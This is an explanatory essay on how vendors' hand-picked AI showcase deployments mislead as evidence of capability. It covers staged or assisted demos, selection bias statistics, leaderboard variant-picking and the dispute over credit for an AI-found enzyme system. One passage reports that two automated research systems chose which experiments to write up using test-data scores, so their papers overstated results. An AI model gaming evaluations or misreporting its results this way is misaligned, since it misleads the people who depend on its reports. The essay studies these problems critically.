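# Cherry-picked showcase deployments as evidence of what AI can do

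## What a showcase deployment is and what it is used to prove

A showcase deployment is a real use of an AI system that its vendor chose to publicise as evidence of what the system can do. It may be a customer's story on a company website, a well-known scientist's account of a solved problem, or a video of a product at work. Readers tend to infer from such cases what the system can do in general. Whether this inference is sound depends on facts that vendors often leave out.

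OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) is a good example of a showcase deployment. A team led by Derya Unutmaz had spent months on a puzzling change in human immune cells, and GPT-5 identified the likely mechanism within minutes from an unpublished chart. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke were stuck on the last step of a decades-old problem of Paul Erdős, and the model supplied an idea that helped them finish. In the accompanying paper, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI staff and outside scientists present short case studies from six fields. OpenAI wrote that the cases show how, in expert hands, the model "is accelerating scientific discovery". Under limitations, it called them "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample", which affects how strongly they support that claim.

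Buyers often have little better evidence than a showcase deployment. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a 23-question form that a coalition of US state and local governments gives to AI vendors. One question is about how well the system currently performs. Of the 39 completed forms they read, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric but left out the number. In interviews, several vendors said they saw the form as a chance to show off their product, including one who wanted to attract as much attention as possible.

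### How a showcase differs from other evidence

The vendor of a showcase picks the case after seeing how it turned out. With other kinds of evidence, someone else picks the case, or the vendor picks it before knowing the result.

Benchmark makers fix the tasks first and then score every attempt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts success from the time a human expert needs. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR publishes its data and code, so other people can redo the calculations. Fithian (2026) did so for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that 30-minute tasks are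 barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A list of successes would not contain the data needed to make this correction.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can either overstate or understate what AI can do. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train towards, which inflates results. On the other hand, a capable agent may fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human. Long tasks are also hard to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing the capabilities that matter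 for AI research as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Real deployments therefore have some appeal beyond marketing, because real work is long and messy in ways that test suites don't reproduce.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the system and who goes without, then compare the two groups. An unprompted user report comes from someone the vendor did not recruit, but users still choose whether to write, and delighted or furious users presumably write more often than others. The report becomes a showcase once the vendor reprints it on its own site.

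A showcase deployment most closely resembles what Kapoor and colleagues call an open-world evaluation, in which an agent attempts one or a few long real-world tasks and evaluators read its logs closely. But they write that "not every agent deployment is an evaluation". For example, Anthropic's agents found real security holes in the Firefox browser, but the main aim was to ship fixes. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work as an evaluation only if someone documented the agent's role systematically and publicly.

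### Four claims that a showcase may support

The running example is an invented company that sells an AI agent for answering customers' support requests. The company has 400 customer deployments and has published eight success stories. A reader might draw any of four conclusions from those stories.

The most modest claim a showcase deployment is used to prove is that the agent has succeeded at the task at least once, and one true account is enough to prove it. This is useful because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, what an agent can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, and a single success gives early warning. They also concede that when the chance of success is low, a single success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

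A rate claim is about how often a system succeeds over a stated set of tasks, users and conditions. It means nothing without specific conditions and a standard of reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, gives METR's estimates of the task length GPT-5 can handle as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, based on the same tasks. An average can also hide unevenness, which matters to a buyer whose tasks are ones the system always fails. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that its GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and varied on the rest.

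That buyer wants a different claim, that the system will work for them. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher of science Cartwright (2012) complains that experts in development economics fail to distinguish between "It works somewhere", "It works in general" and "It will work for us". Her example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which fed children and taught mothers in rural districts with a population of about 9 million. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes there. Bangladesh copied the design, but after six years, according to one charity's assessment, malnutrition was as common inside the programme areas as outside them.

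Cartwright's main target is the randomised trial, which is far stronger evidence than a customer story. Trials are ideal for showing that something works somewhere, as Cartwright (2011) puts it, but they are no better than other knowledge of a past success as a basis for extrapolating. A buyer also needs a very specific prediction. *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance* ties such a prediction to how and when the decision-makers would carry out the policy. For a buyer of the support agent, that means the company's own staff installing it on the company's own records.

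Finally, a reader may conclude that the agent beats the alternative, which could be human staff, simpler software or a rival's product. That conclusion requires a comparison between the two. If a company's response times fell after it installed the agent, the cause may have been another change, such as rewriting its help pages in the same month. A high success rate is not enough either, because an agent that resolves 90% of requests can still do worse than whatever it replaced.

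### How much "AI can do X" leaves open

Even the claim that AI can do something is vaguer than it looks. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) gives a template for claims about AI in his field: in the near future, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Two people arguing over whether AI "can do mathematics" may be filling in each "some" differently.

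The details missing from a showcase matter because the result depends so much on them. In a post about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, Terence Tao warned against treating AI capability as a single quantity. He wrote that it can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a tool gets and how people report the results.

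Kapoor and colleagues tested a claim close to "AI can build and publish an iPhone app", and they reported the details that the sentence leaves out.

| Blank in Tao's template | What Kapoor and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| Some tools | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness (the software, tools and instructions wrapped around a model) called OpenClaw |
| Some expense | About $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had reviewed it; also some eight hours of human set-up |
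| Some supervision | Daily monitoring and five interventions, one of them because the agent had lost track of its login details |
| Some tasks | One simple breathing-exercise app |
| Some fields | Apple's App Store |
| Some success rate | One full run, one published app, after two rehearsals that stopped short of submission |
| Some quality | Apple approved the app, though its sound switch does nothing and its store screenshot has visible formatting errors |

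This evidence shows that AI can build and publish an iPhone app. That claim would be true whether the agent succeeds one time in twenty or every time, so a reader can't infer from it how reliable the agent is.

### The inference in five premises

Suppose a reader of the eight success stories concludes that the support agent works for companies in general. For the stories to support that conclusion, five things need to be true:

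1. The result was as described, and it was the AI system's own work.
2. The vendor did not pick it from many attempts.
3. The site resembles the target population, meaning the full set of users, sites or tasks that the general claim is about.
4. The user resembles that population too.
5. The outcome that the vendor measured is the one that matters, and it lasted.

An existence claim depends only on the first premise. The general claim depends on all five, and the claim that the agent beats the alternative also requires a comparison between the two. If a premise fails, the eight stories no longer support the conclusion that depends on it, but that conclusion may still be true.

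The first premise covers both outright misdescription and the less obvious question of who gets credit. Sawhney and Sellke had brought their proof to its last step before GPT-5 helped, and OpenAI itself attributes the most meaningful progress to teams of people and AI. A reader who remembers only that GPT-5 solved an Erdős problem is giving it credit for work the mathematicians did.

Results can be picked at two stages. Within one task, a system may produce many answers and submit the best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* likened this practice, which AI models often used in 2025, to several students working separately and handing in only the strongest solution. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including the amount of computing. The vendor may then pick which deployments to publicise.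 In the running example of 400 deployments, the company can publish the same eight true success stories whether 8 deployments succeeded (2%) or 360 did (90%).

The missing figure is the denominator, the number of attempts, including failures, from which the reported successes came. For the company's stories it is 400. Without it, readers can't account for selection bias, which arises when the chance of seeing a case depends on how the case turned out. The small number of cases matters much less. Eight successes in eight deployments picked at random would be strong evidence, because if only half of the 400 had succeeded, fewer than one such draw in 250 would contain only successes. Tao blames "severe reporting bias" for much of the confusion over AI in mathematics, where people announce their successes but not their failures.

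Often only the vendor knows how many attempts a showcase was chosen from, and it can draw a random sample of them. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) presents individual scientists' stories alongside an analysis of a random sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI used the sample to describe how much scientific and mathematical work people bring to ChatGPT. It could use a similar sample to estimate how often that work succeeds.

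The premises about sites and users concern external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in others. Cartwright gives the problem a formula. For each unit u, say a household or a company, let X(u) be the treatment and Y(u) the outcome:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

Here a(u) is a baseline, W(u) combines the other causes that add to the outcome, and b(u) represents the supporting factors that the treatment needs to have any effect. A trial that randomly assigns units to treatment level x or x′ measures the average of b(u) across the trial, multiplied by (x − x′). The mix of supporting factors differs from place to place. Cartwright argues that unless each combination of them is as common in the target population as in the trial, the average of b(u) will be the same in both only by coincidence.

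In the running example, suppose the agent resolves 40 more requests in every hundred at companies with up-to-date help pages, and no more at the others. If all eight showcase companies have up-to-date pages, but 100 of the 400 customers do, the average gain is 40 at the showcase companies and 10 across all customers. Skilled users can have the same effect. OpenAI describes using GPT-5 well as a skill that researchers learn, and the people in its case studies were specialists who could tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

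When asked about performance, one vendor in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues cited a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That is a real benefit if the reports are still accurate, but a buyer cannot judge their accuracy from this figure. The Bangladesh project is a clearer example. Caregivers in the programme areas generally learned more about feeding children than caregivers elsewhere, so an evaluator who tested only their knowledge would have reported a success.

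The real cases in the following sections come from medicine, economics and AI. Each is included because either someone could measure the selection, for instance by comparing the published results with a full list of attempts, or outsiders later checked the claim. These cases are therefore selected too, and people are probably quicker to check a claim that already looks doubtful. That makes the checked cases a better guide to how showcases mislead than to how often they do.

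## Staged, assisted and misdescribed demonstrations

The first premise is that the result was as described and was the AI system's own work. This can be false if the vendor stages an event that did not happen as shown, if people do part of the work out of sight, if the vendor publishes only the best of several takes, or if it presents a task chosen to suit the system as an ordinary job.

These faults weaken the evidence to different degrees. A staged event may involve no success at all, or success only at something easier. With hidden help, the success is real, but the system did not achieve it alone. A best take also shows a real success, but it leaves out the failures. Success at a well-chosen task is good evidence about that task and weak evidence about harder ones. Choosing a take or a task is misleading only if the vendor's description hides the choice.

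### Four older cases

The best-documented cases are now history, and newer systems have replaced the ones in them.

Google launched its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video, *Hands-on with Gemini*. In the video, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand signs, while a voice comments as though the model were watching live. The next day, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that Google had admitted this conversation did not take place. Google's staff had given the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage.

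Google had published some of those prompts in a blog post for developers. In the video, the model seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone. According to the blog post, staff showed the model all three hand signs together, asked what the person was doing and added a hint that it was a game. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, defended the video, saying that the prompts and outputs were real but shortened and that it illustrated what products built on Gemini could look like. The model could name a game from pictures and a hint, which is a real but much smaller ability than following a live scene. Google released the larger ability in 2025, when it began letting users of the Gemini app point a phone camera at something and talk about it.

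The clearest case of hidden human help is the shopping app Nate. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that its AI completed online purchases without human intervention, apart from rare exceptions. In an April 2025 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Customers would not have noticed, because their goods arrived. If the allegation is right, the successful purchases were evidence of what the contractors could do. Software agents can now place orders on many shopping sites, but that has no bearing on whether Saniger's claim was true when he made it.

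Tesla's self-driving video of October 2016 is an example of showing only the best take. In it, a Model X drives from a house to the company's offices and parks. An opening caption says that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about the video in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to his testimony, which Reuters reported in January 2023, the car followed a predetermined route that the team had mapped in three dimensions. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and one car had hit a fence while the team was trying to film it parking with nobody inside. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could use in 2016.

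Tesla's filing with California regulators gives an idea of how many attempts a successful demonstration drive might have taken. For 2016 the company reported 550 miles of autonomous testing on public roads, during which drivers took over 182 times, or about once every three miles. If takeovers came at random at that rate, a ten-mile drive without one would happen about once in 28 attempts. A mapped route was probably easier than that, but the figure shows that one drive without a takeover was weak evidence that the next would go as well. Tesla's cars have improved a lot since then. In June 2025 the company began carrying passengers in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat, starting with invited riders and with an employee in the passenger seat.

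In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, which it billed as the first AI software engineer, and chose a convenient task for one of the launch videos. In the video, Devin takes a job from Upwork, a website for freelancers. The customer wanted instructions for running a road-damage detection model on an Amazon cloud server. Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, examined the video that April. He pointed out that Cognition had picked the job, that Devin had received only part of the customer's request, and that it never produced the instructions. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. Brown did the job in about 36 minutes, while the timestamps in the video spanned more than six hours.

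Cognition had also reported at launch that Devin resolved about 14% of the real software issues in a benchmark sample. That was a strong score at the time, and a far better guide to the product than the video. In January 2025, three researchers at Answer.AI, a research company, described a month of trying Devin on 20 tasks. It succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. They found no pattern that would have let them predict which tasks would work. Both results are badly out of date as descriptions of coding agents. The best agents can now handle tasks too long for METR to measure reliably.

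### What inspection found in two 2026 showcases

Outsiders learned the truth about these older demonstrations from a company's answer to a columnist, a court deposition, an indictment and some timestamps. In early 2026 two companies made their demonstrations much easier to check by publishing the code their agents had written.

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, announced in January that its agents had worked for about a week to build a web browser from scratch and had written more than a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of" worked. Programmers who downloaded the code that week could not compile it into a program that would run. One of them, who blogs as embedding-shapes, checked the last 100 changes and did not find a version that compiled cleanly.

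Cursor repaired the code within days. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, then ran the browser and found that it displayed real web pages legibly, though with obvious glitches. This confirmed the modest version of the claim. Inspection also showed that the browser was not built entirely "from scratch", because it used existing libraries to read HTML and CSS, including parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine. Gregory Terzian, who works on Servo, judged that the design could never support a real web engine. The number of lines of code, which had impressed many readers, is almost no evidence of how well the browser works, how much of it is original or whether its design is sound.

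Anthropic's showcase in February was a compiler for the C programming language. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, had 16 Claude agents work on it for two weeks, which cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. Carlini reported that the compiler could build a working Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for three families of processor. Carlini also listed its faults. It needed one component from GCC, the standard free compiler, to start Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

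Outsiders soon found that on some machines the compiler failed on "Hello, world", the traditional first program, because it could not find the standard files that C programs include. The developer Harshanu compared it with GCC and found that it compiled every C file in the Linux kernel for ordinary PCs without an error, but that its linker could not join the compiled files. The SQLite database took about two hours to run a set of queries when built with this compiler, and about ten seconds when built with GCC. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, called the work a competent textbook implementation. These results mostly fit what Carlini had disclosed, though the slowness was much worse than a reader of his post would have guessed.

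Carlini's account helps show how much of the achievement was his, which the code alone cannot. He left the agents to write the compiler and worked on the tests and the harness himself. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault in the Linux kernel, he built a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and left only some files to Claude's compiler, so that each agent could work on a different fault. The agents had a skilled researcher working out how to keep them productive and a finished compiler to check their answers against, and a company without either should expect less.

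### The CRISPR-like enzyme

Anthropic's biology finding of September 2026 is a harder case. Outsiders can check that the DNA pattern exists, but the dispute is over who found it, and they cannot determine that from the DNA.

Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

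Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how roughly 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. In the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that ordinary software for such searches sorts DNA by features specified in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to specify. Catching those takes an expert who looks at the sequences, and experts cannot look at billions. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts as evidence that Claude did the expert's work by reading the DNA directly and noticing the unusual repeats.

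Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares several ways Anthropic has described the human role in the project. According to the announcement, the scientists' involvement was limited to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report divides the project into a search that ran "without human intervention" and a later phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". These statements are compatible if the announcement described only the search, but someone who read only the announcement would not learn that scientists had directed the later analysis.

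Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, has raised two different objections. In September 2026 he told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this. Mestre also said the team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of that story. At the time, he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this research.

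By October his emphasis had changed. He told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same", but he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not prove it had. According to Recul, he now thought it more plausible that the search had relied on a good deal of existing knowledge and human direction. Comments from other biologists make this believable. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, who could have steered a search well without seeing Mestre's notes.

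Anthropic replied in September that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If true, this resolves the worry about training but does not address the October objection. Recul reports that Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment. The company's only real response to the October objection is an earlier statement in its technical report that nobody intervened during the search.

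The dispute conflates scientific priority with Claude's ability. Whether Mestre's team saw the repeats first matters a great deal to Mestre, but much less to anyone who wants to know what Claude can do. If Claude noticed the repeats without a hint, it showed a useful ability even if a laboratory in Copenhagen had privately noticed them a year before. The showcase stops being good evidence of that ability only if Claude had a hint from its training or from the people who wrote its instructions.

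People certainly made some of the choices. Yoon and colleagues write that they chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, which narrowed the search to a family of enzymes already known to be useful in biotechnology. It matters how much further the prompt went, because "high-level direction" could describe a request to look for anything odd near these enzymes or a request to look for long repeats beside them in large viruses. The second request would have given away much of the answer.

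On balance, the evidence favours Anthropic's account of the search itself. The company has made a specific statement that its own logs could disprove, while Mestre has offered a plausible alternative without direct evidence. That is enough to believe that Claude flagged the repeats. Whether it did so "autonomously" depends on how much the instructions had narrowed the search, which the evidence doesn't establish.

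The word "discovered" is also open to dispute. Anthropic's scientists showed that during infection the virus's repeats are copied into separate short RNA molecules, so the repeats do something, but nobody knows what the system is for. Bot Mutiny quotes the technical report's admission that its authors "have not shown that the RT [the enzyme] is active". *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), reported one biologist's complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. However, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

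Anthropic had published a better-documented biology showcase shortly before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports the company's claim that Claude designed small proteins to latch on to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Anthropic says that between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. The account therefore includes a denominator and results from outside Anthropic's own laboratory. But testing a protein cannot show who had the ideas behind it, so this evidence would not settle a dispute like Mestre's.

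### Records that would settle attribution

Four kinds of record would settle most of these disputes, and companies that run agents usually have them already or could easily keep them.

The full text of the prompts matters most, including the standing instructions in the harness, any reference material the agents received, and the prompts from earlier trial runs. The earlier prompts matter because a scientist who has watched three searches miss something can write a fourth prompt that looks general but steers the agents towards it. For ART, a biologist could read the prompt in a few minutes and judge whether it pointed towards repeats.

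Complete logs would show where an idea first appeared. Recul mentions that Anthropic published one agent's reaction to the DNA, which it called "spectacular". An extract like that is good evidence that the agent recognised something, but the company chose what to publish. Outsiders would need timestamped logs of all 949 sessions counted in the technical report to see whether the agent had already met the idea in its instructions or in another agent's notes. They would also need to know how human reviewers handled the 20 reports they received after the search. If the reviewers picked ART out of mostly uninteresting reports, they supplied some of the judgement.

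A list of human interventions should include everything people did between the first prompt and the published result, with the reason for each. Kapoor and colleagues kept such a list for their iPhone app. A list for the C compiler would include Carlini's change to the tests. One for the ART project would include the scientists' directions during the second phase. Summarizing these as "the authors directed the analysis" would be too coarse, because that could mean either choosing which graph to draw or having the central idea.

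Cost is a check on the other three, because a total that includes abandoned runs and staff hours would reveal help that nobody thought to list. If the prosecutors' account is right, Nate's payroll would have revealed the contractors immediately. Anthropic's technical report lists 215.6 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) and 21.5 hours for the ART search. These figures cover the model's computation but leave out the biologists' work.

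None of these records would show whether a model's training data already contained the answer. To find out, someone would have to search that data for Mestre's drafts and analyses. Anthropic has good reasons to keep the data private, and Mestre has good reasons not to publish a dissertation early to help the search. An outside examiner whom both trust could do the search in confidence and publish only the result.

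## What a success picked from many attempts can show

Good records can establish that an AI system did what its vendor described, but they do not rule out that the vendor picked the result from many attempts.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a system succeeds at each attempt with probability p, and one attempt has no effect on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

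1 − (1 − p)^N

| Attempts | System that succeeds 1% of the time | 5% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 400 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A system that fails 19 times in 20 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts. One that fails 99 times in 100 needs 299 attempts for the same chance, which is still few for a company with thousands of users.

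The invented company with the support agent has 400 deployments and eight success stories. If the agent's true success rate is 5%, the company can expect about 20 successes, and the chance of getting at least eight is 99.94%. If the true rate is 50%, it can expect about 200, and at least eight are nearly certain. Statisticians compare the two rates by dividing the second probability by the first, which gives about 1.0006. A reader who started out thinking the rates equally likely should now be 50.02% confident in the higher one.

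The stories prove that at least eight of the 400 deployments, or 2%, succeeded. They don't guarantee the same rate among the next 400 customers, because an agent with a 1% chance of success at each customer would still produce eight or more successes about one time in 20.

Suppose instead that the company names one customer before installing the agent and promises to publish the result whatever it is. A success is ten times more likely if the agent's success rate is 50% than if it is 5%, so seeing one should raise the same reader's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 91%. One deployment chosen in advance is much better evidence than eight chosen afterwards. The promise to publish is essential, because if the company named all 400 customers in advance but kept quiet about the failures, its successes would be no better evidence than ones picked afterwards.

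The formula can overstate how much repeated tries at the same task help. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran GPT-5 Pro twice on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 48 research-level mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems in each run and eight across the two, so it solved four both times. If every problem had the same one-in-eight chance each time, the two runs would have solved about 11 problems between them and would usually have had one or none in common. The model could solve a few problems fairly dependably and most of them not at all, so a second try helped less than the formula predicts. When the attempts are for different customers, and some are easier to serve than others, applying the formula to the average customer's chance of success understates the chance of at least one success.

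*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's ceiling, the share of tasks it solves on at least one attempt, from its floor, the share it solves on every attempt. A reader shown only a picked success can confuse the two. In one worked example, a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves nine at least once but none all four times, so its ceiling is 90% and its floor is zero. A vendor could publish nine true success stories about this model, even though users couldn't rely on it for any of the ten tasks.

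### Why the rule behind a report matters

The Monty Hall problem shows why it matters how a piece of evidence reached the reader. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Provided the host chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats, switching wins two times in three, although most newcomers think the car is equally likely to be behind either closed door. The host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but had only a one-in-two chance of opening it if the car is behind door 1, so the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2.

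If the host has instead forgotten where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3, the contestant sees the same thing, but switching wins only half the time. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Monty Hall problem* explains that the probabilities depend on what the contestant knows about how the situation arose as well as on the two closed doors.

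Grünwald and Halpern argue in *Updating Probabilities* that hearing a true statement is different from merely learning that it is true. A person can safely ignore the difference only if they were equally likely to hear the statement in every situation where it is true.

Success stories do not meet this condition. Suppose the company picks its eight stories at random from its successes. With a 5% success rate, it has about 20 to choose from, so each successful customer has a 40% chance of appearing on the website. With a 50% rate, it has about 200, so each has a 4% chance. The probability that a given customer both succeeds and appears is 2% in both cases (5% × 40% and 50% × 4%), because the selection exactly cancels the tenfold difference in success rates.

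The statistician Glenn Shafer gave a formal version of this point in 1985. Shafer (2021) restates it in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating* using the idea of a protocol. A protocol sets out in advance what a person might learn at each step. Shafer argues that updating a probability on a new fact is legitimate only if the protocol identified that fact as something the person might learn. Many statisticians reply that people should simply take into account how they learned the fact. Shafer answers that this already assumes a protocol, and that leaving the assumption unstated is "deceptive" because people often cannot supply one.

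Readers of a showcase usually don't know whether the company named the customer in advance or went looking for a success afterwards. Suppose a reader thinks the two are equally likely. If the true success rate is 50%, the chance of seeing a success story is the average of 50% and nearly 100%, or about 75%. If the true rate is 5%, the chance is the average of 5% and nearly 100%, or about 52.5%. The story is then only about 1.4 times as likely at the higher rate, whereas it would be ten times as likely if the reader knew the customer had been named in advance. Even if the company did name the customer in advance, its story loses most of its value as evidence because the reader doesn't know that.

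Shafer's warning applies to this calculation too, since the reader made up the even odds. He concludes that updating rules are a limited set of tools and that people need other ways to weigh evidence they did not anticipate. The company can avoid the problem more easily by publishing its rule for choosing cases before it has any results.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Many showcases report a number, such as a saving or a test score, not just a success. Picking the highest numbers introduces a further error, because a very high measurement is usually partly luck. Suppose the support agent really saves each of the 400 customers 10% of their costs, but the errors in their estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The eight highest estimates will average about 34%, even if every customer reports honestly.

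The best-documented AI example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published only their preferred variant's score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

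Singh and colleagues treat each variant's score as its true skill plus a random error, since only a limited number of people have voted. With any such error, the highest of two or more scores is on average higher than a single score. If the variants are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of two scores is on average 0.56σ too high, the best of ten about 1.5σ, and the best of 27 about 2σ.

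The researchers also tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was statistical noise. This is correct, but it does not rebut the criticism, because a company that may publish the higher of two noisy scores will tend to publish the one that chance raised more.

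Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new users vote. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. There is good evidence for the 27 variants and the direction of the bias, but not for the figures of 50 and 100 points.

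Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model. It does, and a simple calculation separates this benefit from the luck. Let τ be the standard deviation of true skill among the variants and σ the standard deviation of the error in their scores. If both follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead over the average variant that is real will be, on average:

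τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are equal, half the lead is real, and the other half will disappear when new users vote. New votes are therefore the right remedy. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 more people had voted.

Picking can also happen without anyone intending it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two AI systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal score that included results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for the final check. As a result, the systems favoured experiments that did well on the test data even if their earlier results were weak. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers was 51% accurate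 at judging whether they had faults like this, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

### One success as proof that something is possible

Defenders of showcases have a good answer to these criticisms if they claim only that a model can succeed at least once. A proof's correctness does not depend on whether the model found it on the first attempt or the thousandth.

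A low success rate may not matter much in practice if a computer can easily check the answers. A system that is right 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average to produce a right answer, and a mathematician with a proof-checking program can discard the wrong ones unread. An AI customer support agent with the same success rate would send its wrong answers to customers.

A system can succeed at a task once without being able to do it. A program that picks every word at random would, with enough attempts, answer any question correctly, but nobody would say that it could answer questions. Philosophers have often analysed ability with a conditional: a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. It is debatable whether an AI model tries to do anything, so a version of this analysis for models replaces trying with producing output that is best explained as aimed at the task.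 On this view, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained that way.

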